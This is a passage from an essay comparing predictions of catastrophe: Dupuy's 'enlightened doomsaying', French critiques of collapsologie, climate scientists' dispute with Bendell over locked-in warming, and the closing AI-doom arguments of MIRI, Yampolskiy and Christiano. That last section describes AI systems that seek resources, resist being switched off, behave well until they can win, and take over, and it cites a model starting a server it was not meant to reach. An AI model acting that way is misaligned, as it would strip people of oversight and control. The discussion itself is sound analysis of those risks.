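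Most people would reply that Jonah was warning that the city would fall unless its people changed their ways, and that this conditional claim was true both before and after they repented. Dupuy accepts that such warnings make sense. He gives the example of radio traffic reports, which announce congestion partly so that drivers will avoid it. But he thinks a warning presents the catastrophe as merely possible, and people already fail to take merely possible catastrophes seriously. Even people whose warnings succeed get little thanks. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster did not come, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

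### Projected time

To escape the paradox, Dupuy proposes another way of thinking about time, which he calls *projected time*. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophical study of his work, gives the clearest account of it. In projected time there is one future, as fixed as the past. People form a shared picture of it, and their reactions to the picture help bring that future about. The picture is sound only if those reactions lead to the future it shows, which is the requirement that R(x) = x.

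Dupuy rejects the obvious next step of treating the catastrophe itself as fixed in the future, for two reasons. If people avoided the catastrophe, it would have been both fated and not fated. And if they thought it would come whatever they did, they might as well do nothing. A fixed future also rules out prevention in the usual sense. People prevent something that could have happened, but in projected time an event that is in neither the past nor the future was never possible.

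Dupuy instead fixes a moment after the catastrophe is due and has the prophet speak in the future perfect. Jonah would say, "By the forty-first day, Nineveh will have fallen," which gives no date for the fall itself. Dupuy adds that the truth of a claim about what is necessary or possible depends on when someone makes it. Jonah's sentence, understood as a claim about what must happen, is true on the first day. If the city is still standing on the forty-first day, the sentence becomes false from then on. Jonah therefore told the truth when he spoke, even though the people survived.

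Dupuy connects this reasoning, which can look like a trick with tenses, to a common reaction to tragedy. People often feel afterward that it was bound to happen, though nobody thought it inevitable beforehand. He believes that an event becomes necessary only by happening. Until then, the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence. An essay in The Philosophical Salon applies this to nuclear deterrence. In its account, deterrence can work only because both sides see a future that includes total war, but that future also includes the absence of war, so they are not bound to destroy each other. In Jonah's case, neither certain destruction nor certain survival could close the loop, so Dupuy looks for a picture of the future that includes both.

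Dupuy doesn't ask anyone to believe that time works this way. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, he wants a metaphysics to be consistent and "not true, but useful". But its usefulness seems to depend on people not understanding it very well. Someone who has followed the argument knows that the forty-first day may arrive with the city intact, which she could have learned from an ordinary warning. If she is now more frightened, it is because the picture is vivid, not because of the logic of projected time. Noah's sackcloth also works as theatre. Dupuy's proposal may be more convincing as advice to picture the disaster as already past and grieve for it than as a theory of time.

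Dupuy's loop also faces a political difficulty, because it requires people to coordinate around a shared picture of the future. *Diabolical Diagramming* questions whether those who profit from fossil fuels would ever take part. It retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's story of five wealthy men who invited him to speak about the future of technology and spent an hour discussing how to keep control of their guards after society collapsed. These men evidently took the catastrophe seriously, and they responded by planning their escape. Dupuy admits that enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action.

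### Dupuy's quarrel with the collapsologists

Dupuy and the collapsologists both want people to take catastrophe more seriously. But Declerck and Macraigne explain in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* (2025) that Dupuy thinks Servigne and Stevens close off the future by treating collapse as a certainty guaranteed by scientific data and models. He agrees that a catastrophe has to appear inevitable before people will take it seriously, but he thinks it must also remain indeterminate to avoid a paralysing fatalism.

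Dupuy also has a more general reason to reject scientific certainty about collapse. He separates what people do not yet know from what nobody could find out in advance. It is certain that humans are warming the climate, but the effects are uncertain in a way that more research will not remove, partly because ecosystems absorb damage up to a threshold and give little warning before they cross it. Small events can also send technologies down paths that nobody could have foreseen. If this is right, collapsologists cannot become certain about the future by collecting more studies.

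Dupuy's most concrete objection is to the collapsologists' argument from interconnection. According to Theys, Dupuy argues that complexity makes societies more robust as well as more fragile. A local crisis can bring down the whole system only if it hits a major node in the network, which Theys thinks is not the most likely case. The Thai floods fit both accounts because they disrupted factories in many countries, but the world economy survived.

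Declerck and Macraigne think the dispute is largely a misunderstanding on both sides. Servigne and Stevens share some of Dupuy's worries. They quote his remark that people need to believe a catastrophe is possible before it occurs, and they warn that announcing one too early and with too much authority might help cause it. But if Bonnet is right that Servigne and Stevens predict an inescapable future, Dupuy's objection still applies. He wants people to imagine that the catastrophe is certain while they work to avert it, whereas on Bonnet's reading Servigne and Stevens think it is too late to avert collapse and advise preparing for it.

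In his 2022 essay, Dupuy suggests that a sudden collapse may not be the worst prospect. He thinks adaptation is the most likely response to climate change, and finds it the least cheering, because people can adjust to almost any degree of misery. His example is Easter Island, where, in the well-known account, the islanders felled their trees and destroyed their own society. Two archaeologists, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, argue instead that rats destroyed the trees, and that the islanders then survived without timber for deep-sea canoes, partly by eating the rats. Hunt and Lipo call this a success, but Dupuy asks whether anyone would want to live like that. His question is also uncomfortable for Bendell's Deep Adaptation movement, although Dupuy is describing adaptation as a substitute for changing course, whereas Bendell still supports cutting emissions.

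### The political objection and the reply

Other French critics object less to the collapsologists' logic than to the political effects of their story. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a historian of science whom Treillet quotes at length, argues that they conflate climate disruption and mass extinction, which are well established, with the exhaustion of fossil fuels, which keeps receding. To stay below 2°C of warming, people would have to leave two-thirds of the economically recoverable oil, gas and coal in the ground. Fressoz says that fossil capitalism is thriving and unlikely to collapse, and that this is the tragedy of the situation. If he is right, shortages will not end the use of fossil fuels in time, so people will have to decide to end it, against the wishes of those who profit from it.

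Fressoz has also called collapsologie an "ecology of the rich". Rich people cause most of the damage, and poor people in poor countries suffer most of it. Collapsologists obscure this difference when they say that everyone is in the same boat. Daniel Tanuro, an agronomist, replied that people are on the same ocean but not in the same boat.

Thoreau and Zitouni (2018), in *Contre l'effondrement*, develop this objection furthest. They accept most of the facts in the book but reject the claim that "everything" is collapsing together. They point out that many worlds have already ended, including those of the Sioux at Standing Rock and of British miners under Margaret Thatcher. They argue that a single story about the collapse of civilisation hides these losses and the struggles against them, and presents readers as helpless individuals who must grieve and then find some useful task. They describe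 a campaign website they regard as an offshoot of collapsologie, which lists resistance to an open-cast mine in Germany alongside buying organic vegetables. They write that the story of collapse "robs us of our collective futures", and that a catastrophe has meaning only if people can avert it.

The philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist and sociologist Raphaël Larrère reach a similar conclusion in *Le pire n'est pas certain* ("The worst is not certain"). In an interview with André (2020), they argue that catastrophes are avoidable, provided that people stop treating them as one all-embracing story and make ecology political again. Theys argues that announcing collapse as certain undermines every reason to try to avoid it, and leaves individuals and small communities to adapt as best they can. Bonnet adds that if there is any chance of inventing a pleasant and sustainable way of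 life, people have a duty to put all their energy into it.

Servigne denies that believing in irreversible catastrophes prevents people from acting. He and Stevens draw on psychology to argue that people are more likely to act if they have full information and credible alternatives within reach, and that they also need to mourn the world they are losing. Anger, sadness and resignation come first, on this account, and the wish to act gradually returns. Collapsologists have also had some support from political writers. Wallenhorst and Villalba (2021), in *Les collapsologues et leurs ennemis*, describe collapsologie as an attempt to find a political response to accumulating ecological crises. Attac, the campaign group that published Treillet's essay, also published a reply to her charge that collapsologists are indifferent to political struggle. According to the reply, emissions rose every year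 while economists of different schools debated, and the 35 years it takes output to double at 2% growth have already passed.

Servigne is right about irreversible catastrophes, since people can often still prevent them. His reply is a weaker defence of the claim that civilisation will collapse whatever people do. Thoreau and Zitouni fear that this story leaves people feeling that nothing is worth doing, which experiments could test. But even if every reader became active, they might all grow vegetables and learn first aid instead of trying to close the coal mines.

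The critics go too far, though, if they mean that the book leaves people nothing to decide together. Servigne and Stevens describe three possible forms of collapse: a steady and managed decline, a series of slumps with ever weaker recoveries, and an abrupt breakdown. They think what people do now will affect which one happens. They also discuss whether a democracy could accept measures such as rationing. These are large political choices, but Servigne and Stevens leave out the choice to avoid collapse altogether, mainly because they expect people not to take it. Readers who come to share that expectation will have less reason to try to avoid collapse, which would help make the expectation correct.

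## The climate scientists' reply: what is locked in and what still depends on emissions

The French critics mostly accepted the collapsologists' environmental facts and attacked their politics. In July 2020 three members of Extinction Rebellion, Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, attacked Bendell's science. The political website openDemocracy first published their essay, and Scientists' Warning reprinted it. They called some form of societal collapse plausible unless governments made enormous efforts to limit climate change, and they thought this risk justified mass civil disobedience. But they denied that climate science or social science showed that near-term collapse was inevitable.

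Most climate scientists treat climate harm as a matter of degree. More warming does more damage, and the amount of warming still depends mainly on how much more greenhouse gas people emit. On this view, cutting emissions never becomes pointless, however hot the world gets, because further warming would make things worse.

### Sea ice and seabed methane

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt put the extra warming that Wadhams expected from an ice-free Arctic summer at about 0.4°C, half of what human carbon dioxide had caused by then. They contrast this with a summary of the research by David Armstrong McKay, who studies tipping points. He estimated that losing the summer ice would add 0.15–0.2°C. About half of that warming had already happened, leaving at most 0.1°C to come. Warming on Wadhams's scale would require the Arctic to lose its ice all year round.

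Wadhams was also wrong about the timing. In 2016 he predicted ice-free summers by 2018, but there was still ice in summer when the critics wrote. By then, models projected that the first ice-free summer would come before 2050, whatever happened to emissions.

Bendell replied with notes on each passage of the essay. He accepted the point about year-round ice and corrected his paper, but added that one ice-free summer makes others more likely, until no ice is left in any season. That may be so, but he gave no date, and a slow decline can do little to cause collapse in the near term. He argued more convincingly that the global average is the wrong measure. A warmer Arctic can disturb the jet stream, the high-altitude wind that steers weather over the main farming regions of the northern hemisphere. Several bad harvests at once could do great harm even if the planet as a whole warmed very little.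 But this argument is about food supply and doesn't show that warming has escaped human control.

The critics' other main objection concerned methane frozen under the Arctic seabed. A 2003 hypothesis held that warming could release up to 50 billion tonnes of it within a few years, enough to raise the amount in the air twelvefold. Later reviews judged a catastrophic release unlikely this century, partly because microbes in the water and sediment consume much of the gas before it reaches the surface. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt estimated that Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits together emit 2–10 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuel use, which people can still reduce.

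Bendell answered, correctly, that he had never said the methane release had begun. He also replaced some real-time methane readings in the paper with published studies, because the readings could alarm people without settling anything.

In a February blog post, Bendell (2020) responded to comments by Gavin Schmidt, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. Schmidt said that the permafrost under the East Siberian sea had been thawing since the sea covered it 7,000–8,000 years ago, and that nobody had shown it responding to recent warming. Bendell admitted one clear mistake, which was to say that most climate models had ignored methane. He maintained that the models had underestimated warming, but by his own reading the gap was small. In 2000 the models projected about 0.95°C of warming by 2019, and the world reached about 1.1°C.

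### Non-linear change and tipping points

Bendell also treated non-linear change as a sign of runaway climate change, meaning warming that people can no longer stop. His critics pointed out that many non-linear processes can be controlled. A person's height changes non-linearly with age, and extrapolating from a baby's growth would predict an 80-year-old about 100 feet tall. COVID-19 infections grew exponentially until social distancing slowed them.

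Bendell called this criticism reasonable but irrelevant. He wrote that natural processes as massive as rising seas and melting ice may well be unstoppable once they start. He has a point about the sea, which will keep rising for centuries. But sea level rise is mostly a result of warming and does little to cause more of it, so it can be unstoppable even if warming can still be stopped.

Bendell's supporters had meanwhile found a better argument in a 2018 paper on *tipping cascades*, in which crossing one climate threshold sets off the next. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt noted that the paper was a speculative essay with no new modelling, that it said a cascade could start at 2°C of warming at the lowest, and that the cascade would take centuries to millennia. Bendell replied that they were out of date, and pointed to a 2019 study of tipping points that he had used in his revision. In it, some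 of the same scientists wrote that the world might already have crossed the threshold for a cascade. The critics should have dealt with this serious warning, but the scientists presented it only as a possibility and called for urgent action on emissions.

### What happens when emissions stop

Climate scientists can estimate how much warming past emissions have locked in by asking how global temperature would change if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide. They call this change the *zero emissions commitment*. They measure it from the point when net emissions reach zero, meaning that people put no more of the gas into the air than they take out.

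The oceans are still catching up with the warming of the air, and they draw heat away from the surface as they do. They draw less heat as they warm, so the surface gets hotter. But the oceans and the land also keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers its concentration in the air and cools the surface. The committed warming is the difference between these two effects.

*Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) is the main comparison of models. The researchers used 18 models to simulate the same scenario, in which carbon dioxide in the air rose by 1% a year until people had emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and then emissions stopped at once. They compared the temperature at that moment with the average over the 20 years centred on the fiftieth year afterwards. On average, the models showed 0.07°C of cooling. Individual results ranged from 0.36°C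 of cooling to 0.29°C of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.19°C.

A newer analysis explains why the average is so close to zero. Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, used ten models from a simpler experiment, in which people emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and then stop. Fifty years later, the average effects were:

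+0.216°C (ocean warming) − 0.231°C (carbon uptake) = −0.015°C

The researchers describe the balance as a coincidence of similar rates. Physics does not require the two numbers to match, and the balance varies between models. Eight of the ten models cooled and the other two warmed.

These results are strong evidence that past emissions have not already committed the world to runaway warming, but some risk remains. In one earlier simulation, which stopped emissions at 2°C, the planet cooled for some decades and then warmed again, adding half a degree over 1,000 years. MacDougall and colleagues also considered only carbon dioxide. Ending fossil fuel use would also cut the particles that reflect sunlight, which would cause some warming at first. Researchers also have to correct carbon budgets separately for feedbacks that the models leave out. An editorial summary in Frontiers in Science's *The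 Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* warns that policymakers overlook the chance of significant warming after net zero. That chance is a good reason to aim for lower emissions than the central estimate requires.

### The older idea of warming in the pipeline

Many people have heard a gloomier account, that much more warming is coming even if emissions stop. It usually comes from a different calculation, the *constant composition commitment*, which is the warming that would follow if greenhouse gases and particles in the air stayed at their present levels. The IPCC gave it prominence in 2007, and MacDougall and colleagues say that readers then widely mistook it for the result of past emissions.

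A bath with the tap running and the plug partly open illustrates the mistake. The water level can stay constant only while the tap is running, and it falls if someone turns the tap off. In the same way, carbon dioxide can stay at today's concentration only if people keep emitting enough to replace what the land and oceans absorb. Most of the warming in the older calculation therefore comes from future emissions, which people could decide not to produce.

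Suppose scientists have overestimated, by a tenth, the share of eventual warming that has already happened. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that this would add about 0.5°C to the warming expected at fixed concentrations, but only about 0.05°C to the warming 50 years after emissions stop. There can therefore be more heat "in the pipeline" than scientists thought, with very little effect on what happens at net zero. Confusingly, researchers use the same phrase for both quantities, and MacDougall and colleagues use it in their title for the warming after emissions stop.

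Bendell's original paper seems to have made this mistake. It cited an estimate that the carbon dioxide already in the air would cause more than 5°C of warming, leaving no carbon budget. Gavin Schmidt called this nonsense, and Bendell agreed to say that it was not a mainstream view. Bendell then argued that the details hardly mattered, because emissions would use up the budget for 1.5°C within about five years. That was a decent forecast of what people would emit, but he was no longer describing the effect of carbon dioxide already in the air.

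### What is committed and what is not

Some unconditional claims about the climate are correct. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said in September 2026 that the world would pass 1.5°C of warming, the Paris Agreement's lower limit, within a few years. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) called this the agency's most explicit forecast so far. In October, UNEP's annual emissions report called passing 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even on the lowest path the agency now thinks possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century before it declines.

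Even if warming fell back below 1.5°C, seas could keep rising, lost species would not return and some communities would already have moved (Balkan Green Energy News, *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*, 2026). Reversing the warming would also be hard. Common Dreams quotes UNEP's view that even an optimistic expansion of carbon removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, writing when the 1.5°C target could still be met, expected about a metre of sea level rise over the next few hundred years even if the world met it. They also thought nobody could rule out a further 0.2–1.7 metres from West Antarctica by 2100.

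| | Committed | Still depends on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Passing 1.5°C, with a peak of about 1.7–1.8°C at best | How much hotter it gets, and for how long |
| Sea level | About a metre over the next few centuries | How much higher the sea rises, and how fast |
| Arctic sea ice | Probably a first ice-free summer before 2050 | How often such summers happen |
| Species and communities | Losses that have already happened | Most future losses |
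| Ice sheets, the Amazon and Atlantic currents | Nobody knows whether they have passed a threshold | The risk that they will pass one |

The range in the right-hand column is wide. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the world would warm by 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming this century would reach 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges. Both figures are conditional claims, since each assumes a particular set of policies. Both are about a degree above the lowest peak UNEP considers possible, so roughly a degree of warming still depends on future emissions.

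That choice is becoming harder. To follow the lowest path, governments would have to cut emissions by 18% from their 2025 level by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. Their current pledges would achieve 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Following that path would still give only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, which is as much as McKay expected from losing the rest of the Arctic's summer ice.

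Campaigners disagreed about how to announce the loss of the 1.5°C limit. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) accepts that the breach is inevitable but criticises UNEP for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels. The World Resources Institute's *Statement* (2026) emphasises that people can still bring the temperature back down. Both accept that the limit is lost, and it is possible to say so without saying that everything is lost.

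### Physical lock-in and political lock-in

At the start of 2026, past emissions had not quite made a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. If everybody had stopped emitting carbon dioxide then, the world might have stayed within the limit. Health Policy Watch reports that people could have emitted another 130 billion tonnes from that date and stayed under 1.5°C. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last a little over three years. UNEP calls the breach unavoidable because nobody can replace the world's power stations, vehicles, furnaces and boilers in that time.

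Physical lock-in differs from expectations about what other people will do. Metres of future sea level rise may be physically locked in, because no policy can now cool the deep ocean quickly. A coal-fired power station that runs for its normal lifetime will emit a predictable amount, which researchers call an *emissions commitment*, but its owner could close it early and bear the cost. MacDougall and colleagues describe this as socioeconomic inertia and distinguish it from inertia in the climate. Political lock-in is a still looser term for the expectation that governments, companies and voters will not pay such costs in time.

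Bendell moved from one kind of argument to another in his reply to the critics. They had written that people still had "primary agency in the outcome". Bendell answered, "Who is we?" He pointed out that emissions had risen through 40 years of discussion, activism and policy, and said that nothing was changing because the economic system requires growth. He added that whether the world can stay below 2°C is a question for social, economic and political science. He also denied having said that natural feedbacks matter more than human emissions; his claim was that dangerous climate change will come whatever people do now.

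This is a better argument than the one about methane. Someone could have correctly predicted in 2018, using very little physics, that governments would miss the 1.5°C target. But the argument mostly can't support a claim of inevitability.

Like the collapsologists, Bendell predicts that people will not act, which doesn't show that they can't. His question "who is we?" does raise a real difficulty, because no single reader can make those cuts, and what eight billion other people do may seem fixed to her. But no single voter can change the result of a large election either, and voters together still decide it. Governments, large companies and organised movements also have much more influence than one reader, and because climate change is a matter of degree, they can make some difference without succeeding completely.

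The record also shows more progress than Bendell allows. Carbon Brief reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016. In 2025 they were about the same as the year before, at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that includes the other greenhouse gases. Solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even optimistic forecasts. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put warming under current policies at 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C the year before. All this happened in an economy that depends on growth. But progress is much too slow. The 2026 projection for current policies is no lower than the 2025 one, and the projection for pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Political pessimism is therefore reasonable. Still, since the trend has already improved, it could improve further, though people might also reverse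 it.

### Near-term warming and the step to collapse

Bendell's claim is harder to defend on timing, because it was about the near term. If five years of present emissions add about 0.1°C, stopping them tomorrow would avoid only about 0.2°C of warming over a decade. This favours him in one respect, because the next decade's warming is nearly locked in, and cutting emissions will do little to prevent a collapse caused by it. His critics' point that people control emissions applies much more to the 2050s and beyond.

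But the warming that is nearly locked in is modest compared with what may come later. To defend inevitable near-term collapse, Bendell has to show that societies cannot survive warming of about 1.5–1.8°C. He could rely instead on the 2.8°C that current policies would bring, but that is a figure for 2100, and people have several decades to change it. Political lock-in therefore supports his argument less in the near term, which is his main concern, than later in the century.

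Climate models do not show whether societies can survive the next few decades, as Bendell himself points out. He compares asking a climate scientist how a society will fare with asking an engineer who made one part of an oven how a dinner party will go. In *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, his response to the essay in openDemocracy, he quotes the climate scientist Wolfgang Knorr, who says that his colleagues have only a superficial understanding of how vulnerable modern society is. Both remarks are fair, but they count against certainty in either direction, because nobody can say that collapse is unavoidable without understanding that vulnerability well.

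How much warming will reduce crop yields is still an open question. Gavin Schmidt noted that the large losses Bendell cited for China's rice, wheat and maize assume that farmers do not adapt. Bendell replied that the losses could also be worse, since panic and speculation in food markets can turn a poor harvest into a serious shortage. He also cited a 2019 study that found a rising risk of harvests failing in several of the world's main grain regions at the same time at 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. A rising risk is a good reason to store grain and diversify crops, but it does not make it inevitable that the harvests will fail together, or that governments will be unable to feed people if they do.

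Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt are less convincing on societal collapse than on the physics. They ridiculed a scenario in which collapsing societies abandon 400 nuclear power stations and the meltdowns kill everyone. Bendell rightly complained that he was describing what other people believed, and he counted 26 misrepresentations of his paper in all. Refuting one far-fetched route to disaster also does little to rule out ordinary ones, such as rising food prices that bring down governments. But the critics never claimed that collapse was impossible, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who says it is certain.

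Suppose someone is 90% sure that the climate will become dangerous enough to cause repeated harvest failures, 90% sure that, if so, trade, reserves and new crops will fail to make up the shortage, and 90% sure that hunger on that scale will in turn break societies down. The probability of all three is about 73%. To call collapse inevitable, she would have to be certain of every step. She could raise her total by adding other causes of collapse, such as a financial crisis or a war, as Bendell did in his later work, but the more she relied on them, the less her conclusion would depend on climate science.

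## AI doom as a conditional: if superintelligence is built with present methods

Most of the dispute about Bendell is over whether people can still prevent the collapse he predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can prevent the catastrophe they predict by not building superintelligence. Their critics mostly dispute the claim that building it would kill everyone.

### The thesis, clause by clause

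The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shortens the book's thesis. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the full sentence, which specifies who builds, what they build, how, and what follows.

The claim applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds superintelligence. MIRI adds that companies, armies, democracies and dictatorships would all get the same result, and calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb". If that is right, people are mistaken to want their own country to build it first so that it ends up in good hands, because no one would control it.

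Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. They were not worried about any AI that existed when they wrote, so a harmless chatbot is not a counterexample. But they don't think the danger starts exactly at superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers, they suggest that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock.

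For the claim to apply, the builders must also use "anything remotely like current techniques" and rely on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The title omits this condition, which matters because it means Yudkowsky and Soares do not condemn superintelligence itself. The condition is also the vaguest part of the thesis. Developers change their methods every year, and if someone built a superintelligence and everyone survived, a defender could say that the builders had understood AI well enough for the claim not to apply. The thesis would be easier to test if Yudkowsky and Soares said which advances would put a superintelligence outside it.

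Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if superintelligence is built with present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They give no date or probability. *The Problem*, which MIRI published in 2025 with both among its six authors, is slightly more cautious and calls extinction "the expected outcome".

### Two ways out, and what the 90% refers to

People can make one of the conditions false, and so avoid the conclusion, by not building superintelligence or by learning to align it first. MIRI combines the two in one plan. It wants a worldwide halt until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, and thinks the necessary research could take several generations. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, since too few experts could tell a sound solution from a fatal one. Alignment research therefore needs the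 halt to give it enough time, whether or not governments could enforce one.

MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. It said in a 2024 report, quoted in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human AI, and that humanity should build it "only once we know how to do so safely".

The estimate of "upward of 90%" from MIRI's research leaders has a different condition from the book's thesis. It assumes that governments mount no aggressive response soon, and not that anyone succeeds in building the machine. If extinction requires somebody to build it, then:

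P(extinction | no response) = P(built | no response) × P(extinction | built, no response)

A product of two probabilities cannot be larger than either of them, so both must also be above 90%. MIRI's leaders must therefore be nearly sure both that the companies will succeed and that success would be fatal.

MIRI's 90% figure assumes that governments do not respond, so it is not an overall probability of doom, or P(doom). Suppose, hypothetically, that governments had a 50% chance of responding and that a response would cut the risk from 90% to 10%. The overall risk would then be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. MIRI does not say how likely it thinks a response is. Anyone who quotes the 90% as an overall forecast assumes that the chance of a response is close to zero.

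### The argument in four steps

The argument begins with how companies make AI. A large language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the right output more likely. Engineers write the training program, but they don't choose the weights and cannot tell from them how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour. Some researchers who study the inside of these networks have made progress, but MIRI doubts that they will find a separate dangerous part to remove, because the same ability to plan around obstacles that makes an AI useful would make a hostile one dangerous.

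Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training does not determine what an AI wants. They use "want" to describe behaviour, and don't suppose that the AI feels anything. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps, so in their sense it wants to win. They expect training to produce wants of this kind, because an AI that completes long tasks must keep working towards a result when something goes wrong. In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into several servers, one of which the programmers had forgotten to switch on. The model found an open port and started the server itself.

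Training rewards behaviour, and different wants can produce the same behaviour in training. Evolution favoured people who looked for energy-rich food, partly by giving them a taste for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might similarly discover, once it had enough power, that drugging them works best. Or it might want something that has as little to do with approval as sucralose has to do with nutrition. MIRI separates the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue (*outer alignment*) from that of getting any chosen goal into the system (*inner alignment*). It considers the second more fundamental, because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI even a badly chosen goal.

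The third step is that a far more capable system with other goals would displace people. It could do so without malice, just as most people wish orangutans well and still clear their forests. For almost any goal, an AI would do better with more energy and materials, and worse if people could switch it off or build a rival. Economists might reply that even a superior party gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this argument fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over, and points out that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

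MIRI also thinks people would lose any conflict with a superintelligence. A mind that worked 10,000 times as fast as a human one would fit almost 200 years of thought into a week. MIRI accepts that waiting for experiments would slow such a mind down, but expects the mind to find ways to need fewer of them.

The last step in the argument is that developers get no second attempt. At first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can learn from their mistakes. Later it is strong enough to do both, and a serious mistake is fatal. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but they need them to work in the second, and an AI that behaves well while it has no chance of winning may behave differently once it has one. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this with the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that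 engineers could not reach to repair after launch. It stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked during the eleven-month flight, and that vapours which had collected in the feed lines exploded when the engine restarted.

If each of the four steps were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only 66% likely. To reach 95%, the steps would have to average almost 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares think many paths lead to the same outcome, because most goals conflict with human survival and an AI could try several plans for taking over, only one of which has to work. This is a reason for confidence in the third step, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody will find a way to train AIs reliably.

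### Yampolskiy, Christiano and the hope of solving alignment on the way

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drops the condition about present methods. He argues that no technique will ever let people control a superintelligence indefinitely, and compares the attempt to designing a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, research cannot solve the problem, and people would have to never build superintelligence. His claim is still conditional, but it is much harder to establish than MIRI's because he has to rule out every future method as well as the present ones.

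Paul Christiano agrees with MIRI more about the danger than about the remedy. He led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die". His condition resembles MIRI's, but his predicted outcome is less definite because he is confident about the loss of control but not about the deaths.

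In November 2026, an OpenAI board member gave three public lectures in Toronto. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would make the decisions that matter on Earth and nobody could stop them. A few days later he gave further estimates on a podcast, speaking as a private citizen and not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

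| Christiano's estimate | Period | What it assumes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026, podcast | One year | No condition stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
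| November 2026, podcast | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | "Significantly more than" 10% |

His later three-year figure is more than triple the one he gave two months earlier, but much of the difference could come from the assumptions, since the lower figure includes the chance that people slow down and the higher one excludes it. His single-year estimates suggest that he had also become more worried. Constantin reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

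Christiano also gave a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the industry did not slow down. If only a superintelligence could take over that soon, a takeover risk above 10% implies that a superintelligence, if it arrived within the year, would have a more than 30% chance of taking over in that time. That figure is a minimum, and his view may be much closer to MIRI's.

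Christiano and MIRI disagree more clearly about whether alignment might succeed during development. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the *intelligence explosion*, when AI speeds up the research that improves AI. MIRI calls plans of this kind unsound. Christiano does not seem to find the hope comforting either, since he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

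Other researchers are more hopeful. In *More Was Possible*, Collier writes that most people working on the problem do so because they expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough for today's research to be useful.

### Whether any evidence could count against it

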